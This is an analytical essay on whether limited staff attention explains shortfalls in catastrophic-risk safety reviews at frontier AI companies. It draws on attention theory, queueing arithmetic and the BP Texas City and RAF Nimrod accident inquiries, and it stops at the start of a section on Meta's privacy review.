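# Staff attention as a limit on safety work inside AI companies

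## What it means for attention to be the limit on safety work

Organisational attention is the limited time and focus that an organisation's decision-makers and specialists can give to issues. At companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a limited number of people test new models for dangerous abilities, review product launches, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, check compliance with privacy and product law, and apply a published policy on catastrophic risk. One explanation for why safety work falls short is that these people run out of time. A company with money, competent staff and sincere intentions may still do less than it promised, because each new duty takes time from existing ones.

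The claim has two parts. The first is that attention is the binding constraint on safety work, meaning that easing this limit would improve the result and easing the others would not. The second is that when duties compete, the review of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, loses more than other work does. The review is more likely to be diluted than cancelled. The company still carries it out and records it, but with less time, depth or expertise.

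The claim that staff attention limits safety work could be false. Reviewers might have ample time but lack a reliable test to run, or they might give good advice that executives ignore. The claim therefore needs to be worded so that evidence could count against it.

### Attention as a scarce resource

The idea that attention is a scarce resource owes much to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon compared information to rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce because the rabbits eat it. Information likewise consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." On this view, most of the burden of a report falls on its readers. Simon also argued that a new department or computer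 system eases the load on an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out.

"Attention" has to cover both the specialists who carry out a review and the managers who act on it, because hiring can move a shortage from the specialists to the managers. If a company doubles its team of model testers, each tester has more time per test, but the team also writes more reports, and the executives who decide on a release have no more hours than before.

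Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, used Simon's idea to explain how companies behave. In this account, attention includes noticing and interpreting issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and answers (the proposals, routines and projects available in response), as well as focusing time and effort on them. Ocasio argues that decision-makers' actions depend on which issues and answers they focus on, which in turn depends on the situation they are in. That situation depends on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships distribute issues and people among meetings, reports and procedures, which Ocasio calls channels.

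For the middle step, Ocasio draws on field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least of all where a single piece of litter lay in an otherwise clean place. The lone piece apparently drew their attention to the norm against littering. Differences in character do not explain this result. If it carries over to offices, the same conscientious reviewer may catch a hazard in one meeting and miss it in another.

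Channels differ in place, time and procedure. A committee's agenda determines which issues come up, and its deadline determines how long people have to respond. Channels operate within what Ocasio calls the rules of the game, the formal and informal principles about how to get work done and win credit for it. How much people participate in one channel also depends on how much of their time other channels take up. This is the closest the theory comes to the claim about AI companies, because a safety review can lose its best people to another meeting even if nobody has decided that safety is less important.

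Ocasio's paper also distinguishes familiar tasks, which people do almost automatically, as an experienced driver changes gears, from unfamiliar tasks, which need deliberate focus. A privacy check may become routine after a team has done it two hundred times, but assessing abilities that no earlier model had still needs that focus. Losing an hour from the assessment therefore probably does more harm than losing an hour from the privacy check.

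Incentives can also draw attention away from a task. *Attention and organizations*, a survey by Jonaityte and Warglien, discusses a 1991 paper in which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled workers with several tasks and found that raising the reward for one draws attention away from the others. The survey also covers evidence that effort rises before an evaluation date and falls afterwards, but notes that deliberate calculation would explain this pattern about as well as limited attention does. The "garbage can" model of 1972 describes organisations that make many decisions by oversight, meaning that a choice is made before anyone has connected the relevant problem to it.

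Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, call Ocasio's approach influential in research on strategic organisation. Ocasio presents it as a framework of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory. It gives good reason to expect that deadlines and rewards steer what staff notice, but no reason to think attention is scarcer than authority or good tests. The framework's "rules of the game" include pay and status, so it also covers part of what a critic would call commercial incentive.

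### What a frontier safety framework asks of staff

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it then applies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first such framework and dates from September 2023. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but laws such as California's SB 53 now require them from the largest developers.

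The work starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Someone who knows the field has to write the threat model, and at OpenAI an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it. Staff then define a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

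Next, staff have to measure the model against the threshold. They ask it sets of technical questions and compare its answers with those of experts. Some companies run trials to measure how much access to the model helps a novice. Testers also red-team the model, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Seven of the twelve frameworks commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, so that a low score reflects the model's limits and not a weak test. Nine specify when evaluations should take place, typically during training, before release and after it. All of this takes specialists' time, and a hurried team can do nearly all of it badly and still produce a record that looks complete.

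If a model comes near a threshold, the company has to choose safeguards. Eleven of the frameworks cover the security of model weights, and all twelve cover restrictions on what users can get from a model. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The last step is sign-off, in which a named person or group formally approves a model before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. Whoever signs has to absorb what the earlier steps produced, which is the same problem Simon described. Staff also write a system card, a report published with the model that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

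Much of this work recurs with every important model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, counted at most four public updates to any leading company's framework over a period in which each company launched more than four systems and altered many of them repeatedly. He used this contrast in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* to argue that outside assessors with limited capacity should examine whole companies instead of each launch. Staff inside a company can't skip individual launches, so their load rises with the number of launches even if the policy stays the same.

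### Other duties, and the missing staffing figures

Several other duties call for similar skills. An expert in computer intrusion can both test whether a model would help attackers and defend the company's network. Brundage treats security as a property of the whole organisation, and his examples show how much daily work it involves: patching software quickly, deciding whether employees may open work accounts on personal phones, investigating suspicious traffic and sometimes consulting a government about it. Privacy reviewers trace what data a new feature collects and who can see it. Product lawyers check a launch against the rules of each market. Business customers want their questions about security and data handling answered before they sign. The engineers who know a model best are the obvious people to ask in all these cases.

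Overlapping skills are a reason to suspect shared staffing, but not proof of it, because a large company can keep a separate team for each duty. AI companies publish very little about how many people do each job or how they divide their week. A minimum number of reviewers or reviewing hours is not among the nine common elements in METR's survey.

The public evidence concerns a few people and reporting lines at OpenAI. David Robinson, whose departure became public in October 2026, spent three and a half years there and wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That averages one launch every three and a half months, or more frequent launches if he took on the task after joining. Robinson also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*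 (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. This is evidence that one person was responsible for both the policy and a long series of reports under it, but both were safety duties, so it doesn't show whether work on privacy or product law ever reduced the time spent on catastrophic-risk review.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) presents that report alongside OpenAI's denial. According to both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. This could make catastrophic-risk work compete with those teams' other work for staff attention. It could equally put better-informed people in charge of the work. Outsiders cannot tell which effect it has had without data on headcounts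 or hours.

### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, ten reviewers have a total of 300 hours a week. Security takes 90 hours, privacy 80, product compliance 70 and catastrophic-risk review 60. If the first three workloads each grow by 25 per cent, they need 112.5, 100 and 87.5 hours, which adds up to all 300. If those three have fixed deadlines and catastrophic-risk review has none, no hours remain for it.

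Total demand has grown by only a fifth, from 300 hours to 360. If managers had spread the shortage evenly, every duty would have received five-sixths of the hours it needed, and catastrophic-risk review would have kept 50 of its 60 hours. It loses all 60 because it comes last in the order of priority. Work that gets only the leftover hours is also very sensitive to small changes elsewhere. Each 1 per cent of growth in the other duties removes 2.4 hours, or 4 per cent of the original catastrophic-risk allotment. Growth of 10 per cent would remove 24 hours, and the company could still truthfully record that the review had taken place.

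Hours are only part of the trouble, because reviews arrive irregularly and wait for one another. The simplest model in queueing theory treats the team as a single server. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and the team can complete μ a week on average, with the length of individual reviews varying at random (strictly, following an exponential distribution). As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from arrival to completion, waiting included, is

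W = 1/(μ − λ).

With a capacity of ten reviews a week and a first-come, first-served rule, the formula and its standard companions give these results:

| Arrivals per week | Average time to completion | Average number of open reviews | Chance that a review takes over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | one week | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | two weeks | 19 | 61% |

Arrivals rise by less than a fifth from the top row to the bottom, but the average time quadruples. A team that is busy 80 per cent of the time needs most of its remaining time free to keep the queue short, though a manager may see that time as room for more work.

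If the launch date cannot move, the reviews have to get shorter. To bring the average turnaround back down to half a week with 9.5 requests arriving each week, the team would have to complete 11.5 reviews a week, which the same people could do only by spending about 13 per cent less time on each. Reviews can become less thorough in this way without anyone deciding to lower standards. Unlike in the model, real reviews bunch up before launches, people work late, and managers let urgent requests jump the queue, which makes reviews without a deadline wait even longer.

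### The test for a binding constraint

In mathematical optimisation, a constraint is binding if loosening it slightly would improve the best achievable result. By this test, attention limits a safety review if one more competent reviewer, with the same powers, tools and launch date as everyone else, would have changed the outcome.

In the queue example, an extra reviewer helps far more when the team is already close to capacity. Suppose each of ten reviewers completes one review a week, so that an eleventh raises capacity from 10 to 11. At 9.5 arrivals a week, the average time falls from two weeks to two-thirds of a week. At 8 arrivals, it falls from half a week to a third. In the staffing example, two more reviewers at 30 hours each would restore the lost 60 hours, provided that managers reserved those hours for catastrophic risk. Otherwise, duties with deadlines would take up the hours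 the next time those duties grew.

Still, a faster or longer review matters only if it helps a team find a hazard, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release. A team can gain many hours without doing any of these.

The test for whether attention is the limit cannot settle every case, because constraints can bind jointly. If a company has neither a good evaluation for some danger nor anyone free to run it, adding a reviewer alone changes nothing, and neither does improving the evaluation alone. Attention is then necessary, but it is not the binding constraint in the strict sense.

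The other, more fundamental complication is that a company decides how many reviewers to employ, so a shortage of them may reflect its priorities. A rich company that wanted more could presumably pay for them. This objection is strongest over a period of years. It is weaker over the weeks before a launch, since few people have both, say, expertise in pathogens and experience testing AI models, and new recruits take time to become useful. It is weakest for the few people at the top of the company who sign off, because hiring more staff does not give them more hours. Limited attention is therefore a more plausible explanation for particular rushed reviews than for a company staying short of reviewers year after year.

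### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is commercial incentive, since companies earn money and keep pace with competitors by releasing models. If incentive is the real limit, an additional reviewer would find the problem and the company would launch anyway. But the two explanations are hard to separate because, on Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, a strong reward for launching also draws staff attention away from everything else.

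Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, The News International reported. Taken alone, his testimony suggests a shortage of time, but someone sets the pace of the launches. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, Robinson also wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and described former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. This points to safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in daily work, rather than to bad intentions among the staff. It doesn't show whether more staff would have helped.

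If the limit is authority rather than attention, reviewers notice the danger and report it in time but cannot stop the decision. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who want a bigger say on safety, which suggests that some of them see influence as the scarce resource. Authority also depends on reporting lines. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI planned to replace its head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. A combined post might settle disputes quickly, or it might make safety one of several concerns for a busy executive, but hiring another reviewer would not change who decides in either case.

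A third possibility is that the science is too young. In an excerpt that METR reproduces from Microsoft's framework, Microsoft justifies its qualitative thresholds by citing the "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess these risks. Definitions of thresholds rely heavily on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and two careful experts with unlimited time could disagree about whether a model had met them. More staff time would not resolve that disagreement in the short run, but it might in the long run, because the people who could design better tests are often busy running the existing ones. Immature measurement can result from earlier shortages of attention, but also from the difficulty of the questions.

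Finally, safety work can be limited by computing power, which both evaluations and research need. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on preventing AI from disempowering humanity. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent. More staff could hardly have made up the difference. Launch reviewers, however, may need much less computing power than a research team. Since a company divides up its own machines, a shortage of computing power, like a shortage of reviewers, raises the question of who sets priorities.

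### Three questions for any case

Rosters, time records and staff testimony can show whether the duties competed for the same people. Organisation charts help somewhat, but a resemblance between two kinds of work supports only an inference that they did.

To judge whether a model's safety review was less thorough, one can compare the days allotted, the tests run and the outside experts consulted with those for earlier models. A shorter review is weak evidence on its own, since automated testing may do the same work in less time. Skipped steps, unread results and late changes that nobody retested are stronger evidence.

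The third question is whether more attention alone would have changed the result. It is the hardest of the three to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence that more attention would have helped is a later review, with the same tools and powers, that caught what the hurried one missed. If a warning reached the decision-makers in time and did not change their decision, that is the best evidence against. The answer can easily be no even when the answers to the first two questions are yes. For example, staff may have had competing duties and the review may have become less thorough, but the company would have released the model anyway.

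## Two accident inquiries: BP Texas City and RAF Nimrod

Accident investigators see evidence that outsiders to AI companies do not, such as internal emails, budgets, bonus schemes and testimony from the managers involved. Two inquiries from the 2000s used such evidence to trace what had occupied managers' attention in the years before a disaster. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

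### What BP measured at Texas City

The explosion happened while workers were restarting a processing unit. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. An idling vehicle probably ignited the cloud. Site policy required managers to sign a checklist before a startup, confirming among other things that everyone not needed for it had left the area. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that staff carried out none of the checklist's steps for this startup. Most of the people killed or injured had no need to be near the unit.

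Refineries distinguish personal safety (preventing slips, falls and similar injuries to individual workers) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases). At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up and paid for an independent panel of 11 people under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, found "material deficiencies" in safety across BP's five US refineries, as the Board noted in a statement. The panel's central finding, which Izundu quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal, was that BP had mistaken falling personal-injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

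The arithmetic of the injury rate shows how easy that mistake is. The standard American measure is

rate = (injuries and illnesses × 200,000) / hours worked.

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working 2,000 hours a year each, so a rate of 1 means one case per 100 full-time workers. The rate excludes deaths. Suppose a site with 1,000 workers cuts its cases from 20 a year to 10, which halves the rate from 2 to 1. If corroding pipes meanwhile raise the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, there will still be no explosion in 19 years out of 20, and a manager who watches only the rate will see steady progress. The federal workplace regulator had a similar problem, because its inspectors concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to other hazards, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007).

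Reports to BP's chief executive also left out bad news. Each refinery head wrote an annual safety report, a vice president's staff merged it with those of other refineries, and managers condensed the result again before it reached the chief executive. In 2004 Texas City had three major incidents and three deaths. The refining division's report to the chief executive for that year mentioned none of them and described "real advancements" in safety. Simon wanted a reporting system to take in more information than it puts out, and BP's did, but the information it left out included the deaths.

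Bonuses reinforced the pattern. Cost categories made up half of the refinery's bonus formula and safety a tenth, and for 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. The process safety staff kept figures on completed follow-up actions, equipment inspections and relief-valve tests, but none of these affected anyone's bonus. Texas City put a great deal of effort into safety, including a programme in which staff watched colleagues at work and reported unsafe behaviour. Staff filed 48,000 of these reports in 2004, more than 130 a day, but the programme did not usually look at process safety. Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks would predict this result.

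### Five people and a series of warnings

The refinery's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators. They led every hazard analysis of the units, oversaw the system for reviewing 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year, coordinated audits, and decided which incidents to investigate as process safety failures. The changes alone come to 300 to 400 a year for each of the five, or six to eight a week. This suggests that few changes got a close look from a specialist, though it doesn't prove that the group was overloaded, because overseeing a review takes less time than doing one.

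The group had also lost standing. The refinery had belonged to Amoco, whose central process safety group reported to a senior vice president and issued detailed standards. After BP and Amoco merged, BP split up these functions and replaced the formal central organisation with voluntary committees. The Baker Panel concluded that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence on strategy. Adding coordinators at the refinery would not have given any of them more influence.

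In 2002 a new site director found the Texas City refinery's equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. Executives in London saw its findings, which included more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years and serious concern about a major accident. The study rated personal safety as excellent and process safety as deficient, and it recommended $235 million of extra maintenance. A follow-up traced the decline to a decade of cuts, including a 41 per cent fall in maintenance spending over seven years. That October, BP's London headquarters told its refineries to curb spending because the refining business was in "crisis mode". Managers at Texas City later proposed spending $150 million over five years, mostly on infrastructure such as piping. Nobody carried out the study of the process units that the 2002 report had called for.

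In 2004 the manager in charge of process safety at Texas City co-wrote an article on three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Its main lesson was that preventing major accidents takes a specific focus on process safety, beyond ordinary safety management. The manager knew this and had evidently found time to think about it, but did not control the budget or the bonus formula.

Overall, Texas City is weak evidence that attention was what limited safety work. Executives paid attention to the wrong measure, and five specialists had a great deal to do. But the company had the warning in writing three years before the explosion, and it chose to spend less than its own study had recommended. The head of at least one other refinery thought the company-wide target of a 25 per cent cut was unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, so managers had some choice.

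### Savings and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence

The Nimrod inquiry found a closer link between competing duties and a neglected review. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* opens with a report from 1998, when the aircraft were nearly 30 years old. A team of inspectors warned that the RAF was trying to keep up historical levels of flying with too few people, and called for "highly attentive" management. Officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

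That same year the government began a long reorganisation of defence. In 2000 the ministry merged the logistics branches of the army, navy and air force into a single organisation. Its chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a goal of cutting its costs by 20 per cent within about five years. By 2002 the organisation had fallen behind. The consulting firm McKinsey calculated that each day of delay cost 1.7 million pounds, and recommended cutting staff by 20 to 40 per cent. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, sped up the programme. The organisation's business plan for 2003 listed 12 top risks, none of which concerned safety or airworthiness.

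One of the two effects Haddon-Cave describes is "dilution", by which he means the erosion of the whole system for keeping aircraft airworthy. In the 1990s a chief engineer had overall responsibility for the safety of all RAF fleets, and a wing commander and four squadron leaders worked full time checking the teams that managed each aircraft. One witness said this staffing "allowed you to do a lot of digging". The ministry then abolished the chief engineer's post, let full airworthiness audits lapse, and folded the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a new centre that had authority to audit only one level down. In 2005 the centre reported that people saw the system as confusing and "seemingly dysfunctional".

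Responsibility meanwhile moved to about 100 project teams, each of which managed its own equipment with great freedom. A senior official told Haddon-Cave that "Project Engineers were lonely." Haddon-Cave objected that safety cuts across all projects and, unlike a project, has no budget or delivery date. An organisation that makes its projects more independent therefore needs stronger outside checks, but the ministry was removing checks.

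"Distraction" referred to the effect on the people who remained. The head of the Nimrod team, Group Captain George Baber, had to find savings, reorganise the team, support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keep the aircraft flying past its planned retirement because its replacement was late. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, gave "materially less priority and personal attention" to the Nimrod's safety review than it needed. He thought the pressure partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. He accepted Baber's account of how the balance between business and safety had shifted, even though he criticised Baber by name and Baber had an interest in blaming the organisation.

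Evidence of competing duties is rarely this direct, because it concerns named people, a particular review and the tasks that displaced it. It also separates two effects that usually occur together. Cuts leave an organisation with fewer people, and a programme of change takes up the time of those who stay, so a savings programme can take up staff attention before it saves any money.

### The Nimrod's safety case

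The neglected review was the aircraft's safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and Baber's team, the customer, drew it up with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. None of the three parties corrected these faults before the work was declared finished.

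Other parts of the ministry did little checking. An engineering policy office had three people for airworthiness work. One of them, a major, advised the project teams on safety cases, although the teams were supposed to recruit their own specialists. In 2002 outside consultants reported that the ministry used the term "independent safety assurance" inconsistently. Some people took it to mean advisers, while others took it to mean assessors, assurers or auditors. The consultants attributed the inconsistency largely to resources. A team could believe in good faith that someone independent had checked its work when that person had only given advice.

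Haddon-Cave also listed common faults of safety cases in general, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces part of the list. People write safety cases to reach the answer they want, auditors check the process that produced the document instead of its content, and the finished document goes unused. These faults can persist however many staff are assigned to the work.

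Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than 400,000 pounds, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, so a simple shortage of time does not explain its errors. In the same passage, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who believes that will find little even with a free month. The assumption also made it easier to give the time to something else, so complacency and distraction probably reinforced each other. An additional engineer who shared the assumption would have changed nothing, but the old audit team, whose members had no savings to deliver, might have caught the errors. If so, the Nimrod lacked attention from people with no other task.

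### Safety work and safety clutter

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, try to explain how an organisation can do so much in the name of safety with so little effect. They define safety work as activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that because prevention is very hard to measure, organisations rely instead on evidence that people have done safety work. The 48,000 observations at Texas City fit this description well.

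Rae and Provan's paper presents a theoretical model and no field data. Rae and Provan do not dismiss safety work that prevents no injuries, because an organisation could not operate without convincing outsiders that it was doing enough. A document that does nothing to prevent injuries may still be necessary for that purpose, which makes it hard to get rid of.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) examined through fieldwork how safety professionals spend their time. They spent most of it on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social contact. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The last finding is about authority, and the others suggest that giving safety professionals fewer duties would not automatically produce better safety work.

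In a 2018 study, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for safety activity that uses up resources without making operational work safer. They described three ways it builds up: staff do the same check twice under different names, apply a rule where its hazard does not exist, or specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a burden. They also found that safety tasks accumulate because they are easier to add than to remove, and because accidents prompt additions while hardly anything prompts removals.

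The most recent work, *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), covers the North American construction industry, where the rate of deaths and serious injuries has stopped falling. The researchers held three full-day focus groups with 29 experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours shadowing crews on 11 building sites. They sorted their findings into 11 types of clutter. Some activities are worthless. Others would be useful but are excessive, irrelevant to the job at hand or out of reach of the workers who need them. The distinction matters when cutting duties, because deleting a useful check just because its form is too long would remove protection.

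The paper's most relevant argument for the claim about AI companies is that planning and verifying controls against fatal hazards competes with other safety demands for limited attention, just as catastrophic-risk review competes with privacy checks. This is a premise of the study, not a result. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed to establish a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries. Their data consist of what practitioners regard as waste, and someone who finds a form tedious may be wrong about its value.

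### How attention fades after an accident

If attention is scarce, an accident should redirect it, though perhaps not for long. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on all pharmaceutical companies that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004. In their account, a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and away from other concerns such as efficiency or innovation. The effect weakens over time, the other concerns return, and new errors follow.

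The test is better evidence of a general pattern than either inquiry, because it covers a whole industry over eight years and does not depend on picking out famous disasters. But it examines companies' focus and does not show whether individual reviewers ran short of time. A company may also turn back to innovation either because it is distracted or because innovation pays.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned the theory into a simulation that draws on Ocasio's view of attention. An error raises attention towards a target level. Between errors, attention A drains away in proportion to how much of it is left, so that

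A(t) = A₀e^(−t/T),

where A₀ is the level just after an error and T is a time constant. If T were 12 months, half of the extra attention would be gone after a little over eight months and about 86 per cent after two years. Knowledge about safety follows attention with a delay, and as knowledge falls, the chance of another error rises. In their simulations, organisations that emphasise safety have fewer errors and therefore also learn less from failure. The model adds no new data, and it assumes the decay that it reproduces, so it clarifies the theory without supporting it.

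Texas City suggests a gap in this account. After the incidents of 2004, managers there did turn to safety, as the theory predicts, but mainly to personal safety. Three years earlier, the site's managers had predicted in a presentation that a worker would die within three or four years unless performance improved. They blamed unsafe acts for 90 per cent of injuries and asked for more participation in the behaviour programme. So attention to "safety" can rise after an accident while attention to the most important hazard does not.

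### How far the inquiries support the claim

An inquiry starts from a disaster and works backwards, which makes nearly any weakness look like a cause. Suppose that managers are distracted at 90 per cent of plants that explode and at 60 per cent of those that do not. An investigator of any single explosion will very probably find distraction, but learning that a plant's managers are distracted would multiply the odds of an explosion by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Neither inquiry reports how common distraction is where no disaster has occurred. The Baker Panel's results suggest that it may be common, since the panel found deficiencies at five refineries while investigating a disaster at one.

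Documents written before the accidents answer part of this objection. The 1998 inspectors and the 2002 study team described the problems without knowing that accidents would follow, and both named the conflict between resources and safe operation. But a large organisation receives many warnings, and an investigator naturally quotes the ones that came true.

Cost pressure is harder to separate from distraction, because both organisations cut budgets and lost focus on major hazards at the same time, and the cuts could have caused the accidents on their own. At Texas City, cost is the stronger explanation, because spending on the recommended maintenance would have reduced the danger even if executives had kept misreading the injury rate. Inattention explains more of the Nimrod accident, because the safety case had a budget and four years but its managers did not take enough care over it. However,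 the ministry also declined some modifications that would have improved airworthiness because it lacked the funds. In both organisations, senior people had decided what everyone else would be busy with. This is why Haddon-Cave held Cowan and Pledger particularly responsible.

### What carries over to AI companies

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger. They list six recurring faults: organisations misjudge risk, reward growth and speed, are always rushed, suppress bad news, assume that safe components add up to a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. For each, they give examples from past accidents and a counterpart in AI, such as reviewers who cannot veto a launch. Like the inquiries, the paper reasons from disasters and has no comparison group, so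 it makes the analogy plausible but cannot show how common these faults are at AI companies.

The confusion over injury rates applies most readily to AI companies. Kroll and colleagues criticise developers for treating benchmark scores as proof of safety. Like injury rates, these scores are frequent, cheap and easy to improve. A company can count its chatbot's offensive answers every day, but it has no daily count of how close a model has come to helping someone make a pathogen. If companies promote and praise staff for improving numbers that are easy to move, work on catastrophic risk would lose attention, as process safety did at BP. Outsiders would need to see the companies' bonus and promotion criteria to know whether they do this.

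BP's break-up of Amoco's process safety group also resembles what OpenAI reportedly did in July 2026, when it spread the work of its Preparedness team across existing teams. The change at BP weakened the specialists because they no longer reported to senior executives. Whether the same happened at OpenAI depends on whom the new risk leads report to and what other work they have.

BP and the ministry were under pressure to cut spending on ageing equipment, whereas leading AI companies are growing quickly and hurry to release new models. Growth removes the loss of staff that was one cause of the Nimrod's troubles, but it can reproduce the other cause, constant change. Hiring also doesn't relieve the pressure immediately. Kroll and colleagues recall the finding from software engineering that adding programmers to a project often slows it down, because coordination gets harder. A team of n people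 has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so growing from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

AI companies also differ from older industries, including the nuclear plants that some critics hold up as a model for them, in how predictably staff time improves safety. Refinery engineers knew how to inspect a pipe and test a relief valve, so another hour of their work improved safety by a fairly predictable amount. The benefit is much less certain when staff spend an hour deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. Extra attention alone may therefore achieve less at an AI company than the inquiries suggest.

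Kroll and colleagues would also dispute part of the claim about AI companies. They reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself and of risks from hypothetical future inventions, because they think it draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. On their view, concern about speculative catastrophes may crowd out attention to people whom existing products already hurt, rather than the reverse. Both worries assume that attention is limited but differ over which work deserves more of it. BP's experience counts against deciding this by which harms are already visible, because minor injuries were visible at Texas City every week.

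Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture, the remedy many companies would choose, as a component. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism of engineers who regard culture as something to install, like an operating system. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to carry out those actions. A company can appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that assigned devil's advocates have limited effects when their dissent is not genuine. Genuine dissent can also fail, as it did when several engineers objected repeatedly before the Challenger launch. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that documents can help people think through a decision or can amount to symbolic compliance, which means adopting a rule's forms without its substance.

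Their best example of a practice that works comes from the technology industry itself. In site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult, and they must account for it afterwards. Because management has already made the decision, engineers do not have to win the argument again before every launch. The method suits outages because they are frequent enough to count. Since no company could accept a set number of catastrophes each month, an equivalent for catastrophic risk would have to fix something else countable in advance,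 such as the number of days that reviewers get with a finished model.

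## Privacy review at Meta under a government order

A government, like a company's own managers, can set the terms of a review in advance. Since 2020, a government order has required Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The review covers personal data rather than catastrophic risks, but it is legally required, has an outside assessor, and has published figures for staff and workload, which are hard to find for safety reviews at AI companies.

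### What the order requires

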